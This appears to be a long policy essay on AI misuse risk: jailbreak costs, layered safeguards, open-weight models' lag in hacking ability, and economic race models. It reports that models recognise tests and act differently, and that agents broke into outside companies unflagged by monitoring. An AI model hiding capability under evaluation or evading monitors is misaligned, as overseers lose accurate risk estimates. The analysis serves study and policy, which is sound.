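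*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend on a reliable jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In tests of four leading models in July 2026, FAR.AI needed less than $300 to defeat either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5, and only $24 in the area where Grok was weakest. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, so the estimate of $14,000 for these models is a lower limit on what a universal jailbreak would cost. Cost is more useful than a success rate for estimating g, because an assessor can compare it with what a given kind of attacker is able to spend.

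In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, using them as ordinary customers might. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that all four produced workable plans for a bombing or an attack on the power grid, each in under 12 hours. In the terms Clymer and colleagues use, the safeguards delayed the investigators by at most a day or so, which wouldn't put off a committed terrorist. This result bears on g, while u concerns how much such plans add to what the same person could find with a search engine.

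These failures also vary in severity. A simple tally would count a jailbreak that unlocks one rude answer the same as one that unlocks expert help with weapons. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, proposed a severity scale modelled on the one that security teams use for software flaws. It grades a jailbreak by the capability it gives an attacker, how widely it works, and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*).

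### Why layers stop less than they seem to

Suppose a developer has three layers, each of which stops 90% of dangerous attempts. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Independence is a lot to ask. A request disguised well enough to fool the model may fool the classifier for the same reason, and the person who wrote it may be good at this. Suppose instead that an attempt which beats the first layer beats each later one half the time. Then

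0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5%

gets through, 25 times as much. A fourth layer of the same kind would only halve that, to 1.25%, whereas a fourth independent layer would have cut 0.1% to 0.01%. Once failures overlap, a developer gains more from a layer that works differently, such as an identity check, than from another filter that reads the same text.

Overlap can be even worse. If one attempt in ten comes from an expert who beats every layer, and the other attempts beat none, each layer stops 90% when tested alone, as before, but the three together also stop only 90%. Separate tests can't distinguish this case from the first one, so testers also have to attack the complete system and record which attempts got past which layer. Help Net Security notes that layered protections have failed in tests when attackers designed prompts to get past each filter in turn. Some developers have begun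 to estimate the risk that remains with their safeguards combined, according to a June 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum.

The 2.5% is also a rate per attempt, while g counts people. At that rate, someone needs 28 attempts to have an even chance of getting help at least once, compared with 693 at 0.1%.

### Can safeguards stop a sophisticated attacker?

Rescorla thinks safeguards can't stop misuse. People can phrase a request in endless ways, so no filter can check them all, and he doesn't expect the contest between new jailbreaks and new defences to end in the near future, "if ever". Sophisticated attackers can also download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards with little loss of ability. He grants that safeguards on closed models are "modestly effective", but concludes that policy has to concentrate on limiting the damage from misuse, because preventing it isn't practical.

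The test results support his main point, since AISI, the GAO and Gray Swan's best contestants all got past the safeguards. But his conclusion is about sophisticated users, and most attackers aren't sophisticated. Three quarters of the entrants in a contest with prize money failed to break anything. *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, treats the attempts at misuse as a reason to invest in safeguards.

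The benefit of stopping only less skilled attackers depends on how much of the harm they would do. Suppose 50 of 1,000 would-be attackers are sophisticated, and safeguards stop 80% of the other 950 but none of the 50. Then 240 still get help, so g falls from 100% to 24%. If all 1,000 would do equal harm with the model's help, the added harm falls by 76%. If each sophisticated attacker would do ten times as much harm as each of the others, it falls by about 52%. If only the 50 could carry out the attack at all, the added harm doesn't fall.

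The last case may fit biological weapons less well than it seems to, because a trained biologist may be a novice at jailbreaking. An attacker who has to recruit a second person, pay for help or open a string of accounts also runs a greater risk of being discovered. Even Rescorla's sophisticated attacker gets slightly worse results after moving to an open-weight model, and has to supply the computers.

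A stronger objection to relying on cost is that jailbreaks can spread. If a hundred people share a jailbreak that costs $14,000 to find, the cost is $140 each, and people who lack the skill to find one can still use it. But sharing also exposes the jailbreak to the developer, who can buy or read it and fix the weakness, as Anthropic did with Fable. Attackers therefore have to choose between keeping a jailbreak secret so that it lasts and sharing it so that many people can use it. Safeguards on a closed model can keep out most unskilled attackers as long as the developer fixes public jailbreaks faster than people can make use of them.

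## Judging whether safeguards keep pace with capability

A developer that fixes each jailbreak within days can still fall behind if its next model has abilities that nobody designed the safeguards to handle. According to the speed claim, this happens routinely. Capability has grown fast. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering) came out. Models without that technique have gained 6 points a year. But fast progress leaves people less protected only if protective work can't speed up too. An automated test may take hours, while getting every hospital to update its software can take months or years.

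### Less time to test each model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in early June 2026 and Fable 5.1 twelve weeks later, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Fable 5.2 followed in November. Hong and colleagues published the results of their eight-week laboratory trial about six months after its last session, so a study like theirs could not be run and published between two such releases.

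This doesn't prove that developers test less than they used to. They can test one model while selling another, and a release date doesn't show how long testing took. Frequent releases can even help, because old test results are a better guide to a new model when it differs little from the last one. But some steps are large. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch AI's index in October, against 157 for a Gemini model from early September. Nine points is more than half a year of progress at the usual rate, although the September model belonged to Google's smaller and cheaper line. Selected partners had Argon for 13 days before the public did.

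### Models that recognise a test

More time helps little if the test gives the wrong answer. Bengio and colleagues warned in February 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Suppose a model would complete 40% of hacking tasks for a real user but only 10% when it recognises a test, and it recognises 60% of tests. Its measured success rate is

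0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 40% = 22%

and the developer sees little more than half of what an attacker would get. The same model might also refuse harmful requests more strictly when it recognises a test, which would make its safeguards look better than they are. Either error leads the developer to underestimate the risk, the first through u and the second through g.

Tests can also differ from real use without any concealment. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters in September 2026 that developers' published evaluations may not represent how people and companies actually use the models (Gioino, *'We can't trust them completely'*, 2026). He was drawing on incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside companies during internal tests. Both developers had left off safeguards that they use on public versions, and OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what its agents were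 doing. The break-ins were malfunctions, since no person directed them, but they matter for misuse because an attacker might deliberately draw out the same hacking ability.

This problem comes more from a model's capability than from the speed of its development. A developer that took twice as long to build the same model would face the same difficulty, and the extra time would help only if its evaluators used it to build tests that resemble real work.

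### Harm that shows up late

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may lock in measures that don't work, and if they wait for firm evidence, people may get hurt in the meantime. Disclosure conventions for software flaws can delay this evidence. By convention, whoever finds a flaw waits 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a fix is available, so that users have time to update. Ninety days is slightly longer than the gap between the releases of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so the public may not learn what one model can find until its successor is on sale.

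The researcher Nathan Lambert encountered this delay after arguing publicly in autumn 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability, had leaked in April. He pointed out that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that he considered about as capable, had been available to download for over a month with little visible harm. A wave of critical flaws in widely used software, known as "Black October", followed. A few weeks after making his argument, Lambert (2026) largely stood by it in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admitted he was nervous about it.

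A month without a disaster was weak evidence of safety, since attackers need time to learn a new tool and victims need time to notice an attack. The October wave of disclosures is also ambiguous. Defenders use the same models to look for flaws, so a surge can mean more danger, more repair work, or both.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The spread of abilities to downloadable, or open-weight, models is the best-measured part of the speed claim. Raschka counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

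The lag is longer in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found in October that GLM-5.3 scored about as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. It got 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

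Part of the difference comes from timing, because Lee and Barry published before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were available. Looking only at that model avoids the problem. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it did about as well as a closed model from June on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. So on the day of its open release, Kimi was about five months behind in hacking and two months behind on general scores.

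One likely reason is that hacking takes long chains of steps. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that these models were four months behind on short cyber tasks and nearly seven months behind on a long simulated attack, though AISI considered the second figure weaker evidence. Public benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models, because developers can train their models for these tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

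The Decoder suggests a third reason. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a model distilled from Claude's answers would pick up little of that skill. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, fits this explanation. In a US government test described by NIST, the American standards agency, it achieved the most severe kind of exploit in none of 41 attempts, while the most capable models averaged 20. If The Decoder is right, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous abilities. But Anthropic found that distilled models can also gain such abilities indirectly, and K3.1 Pro closed much of the gap within months, so this protection is temporary at best.

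AISI measured a cyber lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, four to seven months in July 2026, and roughly the same in December. A steady lag is still a concern, because it means that the models anyone can download are improving about as fast as the best closed ones. They are also cheap. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 but didn't get as far. Lower prices may also increase N by bringing in attackers who couldn't afford to experiment before.

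Few safeguards remain once such a model is released. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the non-profit SaferAI also found weak safeguards in Z.ai's previous model. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August, researchers at the company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

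### How long defenders are exposed

AISI treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get an unprotected equivalent. Let D be the number of months defenders need to adapt to a new ability, and L the number of months before an open-weight model has it, both counted from the day defenders can start work. Then

**exposure = D − L, or zero if L is longer than D**

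If defenders need nine months and an equivalent open-weight model arrives six months after the closed one, exposure lasts three months. If the open-weight model arrives after three months, exposure doubles to six. The current lag is close to six months for cyber capabilities and three months for general capabilities, so an assessor who used the general figure to judge hacking would overestimate the exposure in this example by a factor of two. The calculation assumes that safeguards on the closed model hold until the open-weight one arrives. If attackers can get past them, exposure begins earlier.

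A security fix protects users only once it reaches them. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but hadn't yet gone out to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Attackers can therefore use a fix to find the flaw before the fix protects anyone. Lambert points out that they would still have to get people to visit a hostile website.

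Laws usually take longer to introduce than software patches. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management by developers was voluntary at the start of 2026, and that only a few jurisdictions were beginning to make some practices legally required. In June, the heads of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure the risk were meanwhile hampering preparations.

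Governments can act quickly when a single company controls a model. SecureWorld's *Alert* recounts that Anthropic complied with the US government's restrictions within hours after the jailbreak of Fable 5 that June. Mythos 5, the less guarded version, was unavailable for about two weeks and then returned to roughly 100 vetted American organisations. During those weeks Z.ai published GLM-5.2, and no government could have recalled the copies.

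### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattacks by itself. To give defenders a head start, the company withheld it from the public and gave access to organisations that maintain important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Just Security counts 11 founding partners (including Apple, Google and Microsoft) and 40 other organisations. Anthropic also provided $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. OpenAI ran a similar programme.

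Mythos Preview had only a short head start over other closed models. It was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. Within a month, GPT-5.5 had succeeded in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). An open-weight rival is more dangerous than a closed one with its own safeguards, but it took longer to arrive. At the end of September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived, and named GLM-5.3. The programme therefore gave defenders about five months, or slightly more if GLM-5.3 is a little less capable than Mythos Preview, as Epoch AI's index indicates.

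Defenders found flaws much faster than they could fix them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, reports that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their own software. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, where the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those and confirmed 1,587 as genuine, 1,094 of them serious. By then Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked the company to slow down.

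The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic asked people to trust figures it wouldn't explain. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. The patch count was early, since the project was about six weeks old and maintainers normally get 90 days. Keeping unpatched flaws secret is also reasonable. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the totals, and Anthropic conceded that the low number of patches partly reflected an overloaded system.

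Firefox provides better evidence because its maker, Mozilla, published its own results. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview in one release of the browser, compared with 22 found with an earlier Claude model two releases before. Some of the increase may be due to Mozilla searching harder the second time. Repairs still kept up, and Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. But Mozilla has paid engineers and controls its own releases, which most volunteer projects can't match.

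This evidence does not establish how many attacks Glasswing prevented, because fixing a flaw prevents harm only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used it, and there is no comparable set of software that defenders left alone. Early access did shorten D considerably for well-staffed organisations, but much less for volunteers. Anthropic drew a similar lesson when it expanded the project, and began to shift its support from finding flaws towards getting patches written and installed.

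Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that downloadable models were catching up so fast that restricting Mythos no longer mattered. That is right if the purpose was to keep its capabilities from attackers permanently. If the purpose was to gain time, the five months were useful to an organisation like Mozilla but of little use to one that never installed the patches.

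### Evidence that safeguards can catch up

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to the public. Less than three weeks later it released Fable 5, which had comparable abilities and new safeguards. After the June jailbreak, the model was available again by early July, and it then withstood FAR.AI's attacks. About three months passed between the first appearance of the ability and a public version that withstood serious attack. Open-weight developers took longer than that to reproduce the ability.

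Better models can also strengthen safeguards. A developer can build a classifier from a stronger model and use the same model to invent attacks for the classifier to learn from. But the classifier has to be cheap to run because it checks every request, and attackers can also automate the search for jailbreaks, as AISI has done. Still, on the best-protected closed models, some safeguards have become harder to defeat while the models became more capable. This contradicts the strong form of the speed claim, which holds that safeguards inevitably fall further behind with every generation.

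However, Fable's safeguards don't stop someone who has downloaded GLM-5.3, so g can rise worldwide even as it falls at the most careful developers.

### When speed alone raises the risk

The last column of the table is exposure divided by the time between model generations. If each generation brings a new ability, and an open-weight equivalent follows after that same interval, the result is the average number of abilities that attackers can use freely and defenders haven't yet dealt with.

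| Interval between generations, and until the open-weight equivalent | Time defenders need | Exposure per generation | Abilities without a defence, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9 months | 3 months | 0.5 |
| 3 months | 9 months | 6 months | 2 |
| 3 months | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 0.5 |
| 3 months | 3 months | 0 | 0 |

If progress doubles in speed and defenders stay as slow as before, the average rises fourfold, because each period of exposure lasts twice as long and a new one begins twice as often. If defenders also double their speed, the average stays the same. Faster progress alone therefore raises the risk where people's working pace, budgets or institutions keep defenders from speeding up. This applies to volunteer-run open-source projects and to organisations that can't update their systems quickly. It probably applies to biological defence too, since a vaccine takes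 far longer to develop and distribute than a software patch. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models in both biology and hacking.

Rapid progress alone adds little risk where defenders get a new capability first and can finish their repairs before it spreads, as Mozilla largely did. It also adds little risk where something other than capability limits attackers, such as a propagandist's lack of an audience.

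## What economic models of AI races predict about safeguards

Defenders gain little from working faster if developers release models before the safeguards are ready. According to the competition claim, a close rival pushes developers to do this. Economists study this prediction with race models, in which they look for an equilibrium, a set of choices where each developer is doing what serves it best given what its rivals do. These models can show what has to be true for competition to weaken safeguards, but not how real companies behave. Most modellers were thinking of AI that escapes control, though, and some of their results change when the danger is misuse.

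### Winning by cutting safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and µ. The team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is

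**score = c − s**

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The letter e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e, so the cut gains the team ε × s × e/µ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, at

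**s = µ / (e × n)**

or they choose complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster that their formulas give when µ = 2.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
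| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here because each has a smaller chance of winning, and so less to lose by skimping on safety. The exception is when µ is 10 and each team knows only its own capability. With full enmity, the risk is then about 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five, because only weak teams skimp on safety and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

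The size of µ matters as much as the number of teams. When µ is large, skill usually decides the race and a team gains little by skipping precautions. When µ is close to zero, the teams are nearly level and take no precautions. For AI developers, a small µ would mean their models are so close in ability that skipping a month of tests could decide who leads.

Surprisingly, the model predicts that the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. The leading team then sets its safety level at its lead divided by the level of enmity between teams. With full enmity (a value of 1) and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If real developers behaved this way, published comparisons of their AI models would be harmful.

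*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, corrected that result. In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. In the new model, a higher score only makes winning more likely, and a race is more decisive if a small lead raises the chance of victory a lot. When capabilities are published, teams that discover they are far apart compete less, and teams that discover they are close cut corners. The harmful effect is larger only when the race is highly decisive. Today's market is probably not that decisive, because several AI developers can sell similar models at the same time and customers can switch between them, but a race for a single overwhelming advantage might be.

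Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the losing teams' safety affects the outcome. The greater this effect, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each team relies on the others' precautions. This version better reflects misuse, since attackers can turn to the least protected AI system.

### Whether more rivals make it worse

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

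In their model, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, but they race anyway. Dziuda explained in an article by the University of Chicago's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well try to win. Bueno de Mesquita added that this could explain why some executives call for regulation while spending billions on development. Regulating all firms would relieve the pressure on them to race.

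When every firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the effect on the chance of catastrophe depends on whether the market exceeds the critical size. In a market with few firms, the extra resources can lower that chance because firms spend some of them on safety, while in a crowded market they raise it. A government that limited computing power to slow a race between two or three developers could therefore make the result less safe.

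*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three economists, reaches a different conclusion about the effect of the number of competitors. It models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. Two competitors are enough to create the danger, but each additional one makes the group less reckless. How reckless the group can be depends only on its most reckless member. The models therefore give better support to the idea that having a rival weakens safety than to the idea that adding a fifth developer makes things worse.

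### When rivals can stop

The teams in the 2013 model choose once, so none can react to another's choice. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms develop a technology for as long as they like, but neither can restart after stopping. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced firm and ends only when both have stopped. A firm that stops keeps earning money from what it has built, but it loses some of those earnings to its rival if the rival continues.

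In one of their numerical examples, development raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 50% per period and reduces its rival's at a rate of 25%. The firms discount the future at 10% per period, and the disaster comes after one period on average if anyone is still developing. The value of each course of action, in multiples of a firm's current profit per period, is:

- both firms stop now: 10
- both race until disaster: 1.18
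- one firm stops and its rival never does: 0.74 for the firm that stopped

Each firm would much rather stop together with its rival than race, but would rather race than stop alone. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, there is a point beyond which neither will go, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too.

The trouble starts when the news takes time to arrive. A firm that stops first loses business in the meantime, and the danger continues. If α is the growth in a firm's own profit, β the loss it causes its rival, λ the rate of disaster and r the discount rate, endless racing can sustain itself when the average delay is longer than

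**(λ − α + β) / (r × α)**

In the example, this is 0.75/0.05, or 15 periods. If the disaster rate were 0.6 instead of 1, it would be 7 periods. So a less dangerous technology requires faster monitoring, because the firms have less reason to stop. If monitoring is fast enough, both firms always stop eventually, though each may wait for the other to stop first.

Distrust between firms does more damage than delays in learning that a rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh next assumed that each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. With the same numbers and an average delay of two periods, disaster is certain if each firm believes the chance that its rival is willing to stop is below about 9%. Between 9% and about 17%, the firms may stop together or race to the end. Above 17%, two firms that are both willing to stop become unlikely to race forever. Faster monitoring can backfire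 when trust is low, because each firm then loses less by continuing until it has proof that the other has stopped.

These firms can reduce the danger only by stopping, whereas real developers can also wait for safety research to catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. Two level firms pause if they are slightly above the threshold and race if they are far above it. They are more likely to pause when safety research is faster, the hazard is greater or they are more patient. But a racing equilibrium remains possible even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can, so quick progress on safeguards doesn't guarantee that rivals will wait for them.

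### How much a race might speed things up

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When three labs race in the model, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule on how much computing power each lab devotes to capability research, set to maximise the labs' joint payoff, lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

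The gap comes from how much safety a lab demands in return for a month's delay. Gan measures this by the fall in cumulative hazard, which is roughly the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe. Under the common rule, another month is worthwhile if it lowers the hazard by 0.25 percentage points, the monthly discount rate r. A racing lab waits only if the reduction is at least

**N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π**

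where N is the number of labs, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of becoming market leader, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the leader. With N = 3, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 points. The first term is three times r because each lab counts only a third of the hazard its own speed creates. The second is the value of getting ahead of the others, which disappears when all of them slow down together.

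The 18 months are an assumption, not a forecast. Gan took that figure and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. Gan then set κ to the value that makes labs choose that half. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to produce such a race, but not whether it is that strong. The common rule is also extreme, since it leaves only 0.06% of computing power for capability research. If the catastrophe risk at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, a common rule would lower it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

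In Gan's model, when one lab alone slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as a common rule would bring. When Gan raised the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the labs gave up some of the extra safety to go faster. They raised capability research from 50% to 75% of computing power, and the risk fell only to 54%, compared with 4% for the same safety share under a common rule. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers audits but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

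The other way to end the race in this model is for every lab to publish all its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research adds to a shared hazard that the lab bears in full, so the labs slow to the coordinated pace. Gan acknowledges that real publication is late and incomplete. A bigger problem for misuse is that attackers and the developers of unprotected models would also read the findings. In the model, it doesn't matter who reads them, because the catastrophe is AI that pursues its own goals. Full publication might remove a developer's reason to hurry its safeguards while making those safeguards easier to avoid.

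### When other people bear the harm

In most of these models, developers would lose a great deal in a disaster. Every team ends up with nothing in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, and all the firms lose their profits in the one by Fudenberg and Koh. In a footnote, Fudenberg and Koh give a deadly pathogen built by "bad actors" as one possible disaster. Misuse on that scale might ruin AI developers too, but fraud, fake sexual images and most hacking would not. Most of the harm from these falls on people other than the developers, and Bengio and colleagues warn that companies may therefore invest too little in preventing it.

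Suppose a developer could spend another month on safeguards before releasing a model, and the delay would prevent $400 million of expected harm to other people. The developer would have to pay for 10% of that harm through lawsuits and compensation, so waiting would save it $40 million. But it would also lose some sales, and far more if a rival were ready to take its customers.

| Situation | Cost of waiting | Harm the developer would pay for | Decision |
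|---|---|---|---|
| No rival, pays for 10% | $10 million | $40 million | Waits |
| Rival, pays for 10% | $100 million | $40 million | Releases |
| Rival, pays for 50% | $100 million | $200 million | Waits |

The developer waits if the share of the harm it bears is larger than the cost of waiting divided by the harm prevented. This threshold is 2.5% without a rival and 25% with one. If the developer bore the whole $400 million, as firms roughly do in a model where a disaster ruins them all, it would wait even with a rival. An assessor who applied such a model directly to misuse would therefore overestimate developers' restraint.

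Waiting is clearly better for society in all three cases. Even if society lost the whole $100 million, that would be a quarter of the harm prevented, and much of it goes to the rival.

In one respect, liability restrains a developer better than the threat of shared ruin does. A developer that stays out of a race can still be destroyed in a catastrophe that its rival causes, which is why the firms Dziuda describes keep racing. But a developer that delays a release doesn't have to pay for attacks made with another developer's model. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that well-designed private liability deters unsafe releases in the race to AGI, while even the prospect of a catastrophe that kills everyone does not restrain the racers.

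If half the attackers would use the rival's model instead, the delay prevents $200 million of harm rather than $400 million, although the careful developer still avoids all of its liability. Liability is fully effective only if it applies to every developer whose model is good enough for the attack, and it is hard to see how it could work against people who give away open-weight models and have no money to pay damages.

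Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, built the model that comes closest to this situation. They count malicious use among the risks of AI, and their firms pay only part of the damage when a product turns out to be unsafe. A firm can release its product now or test it for one period first. Suppose that the product is unsafe with probability λ = 40%, that a safe product earns a profit of 1 per period, and that an unsafe one costs the firm 2 in liability. Releasing now has an expected value of

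0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2

in the first period. If testing reveals for certain whether the product is safe, two firms that acted together would both test first. But a firm that releases early keeps a share k of the market when its rival arrives later. If both periods count equally, that head start is worth

**(1 − λ) × (1 − λ + ρλ) × (k − ½)**

where ρ measures how similar the two products' risks are. With k = 90% and products so alike that both are safe or both unsafe (ρ = 1), the result is 0.6 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.24. This exceeds the loss of 0.2, so both firms release untested products. If liability rises from 2 to 3, the first-period loss grows to 0.6 and both firms test. They also test if the head start secures only 60% of the market.

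In intermediate cases, each firm would test if the other did, but releases early for fear of missing out. A rush is more likely when the firms' products are similar. A firm whose product is safe then expects its rival's to be safe too, and a head start is worth more when the rival will also have something to sell. This is a realistic worry because today's leading models rely on much the same methods.

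Choi and colleagues also calculated that a firm without competitors should pay D / (1 + C), where D is the total damage and C is what consumers gain for every dollar the firm earns. A firm whose customers gain as much as it does should therefore pay for half the harm. Making it pay for all the harm would keep too many useful products off the market, because the firm receives only part of the benefits. Competition requires further measures, because two firms with the right liability may still rush to be first.

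Firms in their model can also make the opposite mistake of waiting too long to release. When testing reveals little and a rival's release would reveal a lot, each firm may wait for the other to go first, even though both would gain if they released their products. AI developers can similarly learn from how attackers misuse a competitor's model. But Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and prevent further damage. That is roughly true of closed models but not of open-weight ones, so releasing an open-weight model early is more harmful to everyone else than their analysis implies.

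### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. If that is right, neither side has reason to keep a promise to wait unless somebody enforces it. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that an arms control agreement on superintelligence would be very unstable because the temptation to break the agreement and win would be too strong.

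*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes this with a simple calculation. Let W be the value of winning the race with an AI that stays under control, D the loss if the winner's AI escapes control, and q the probability that it does. If the other side has stopped, building alone brings an expected (1 − q) × W − q × D, and stopping too brings 0. Building is the better choice only if

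**q < W / (W + D)**

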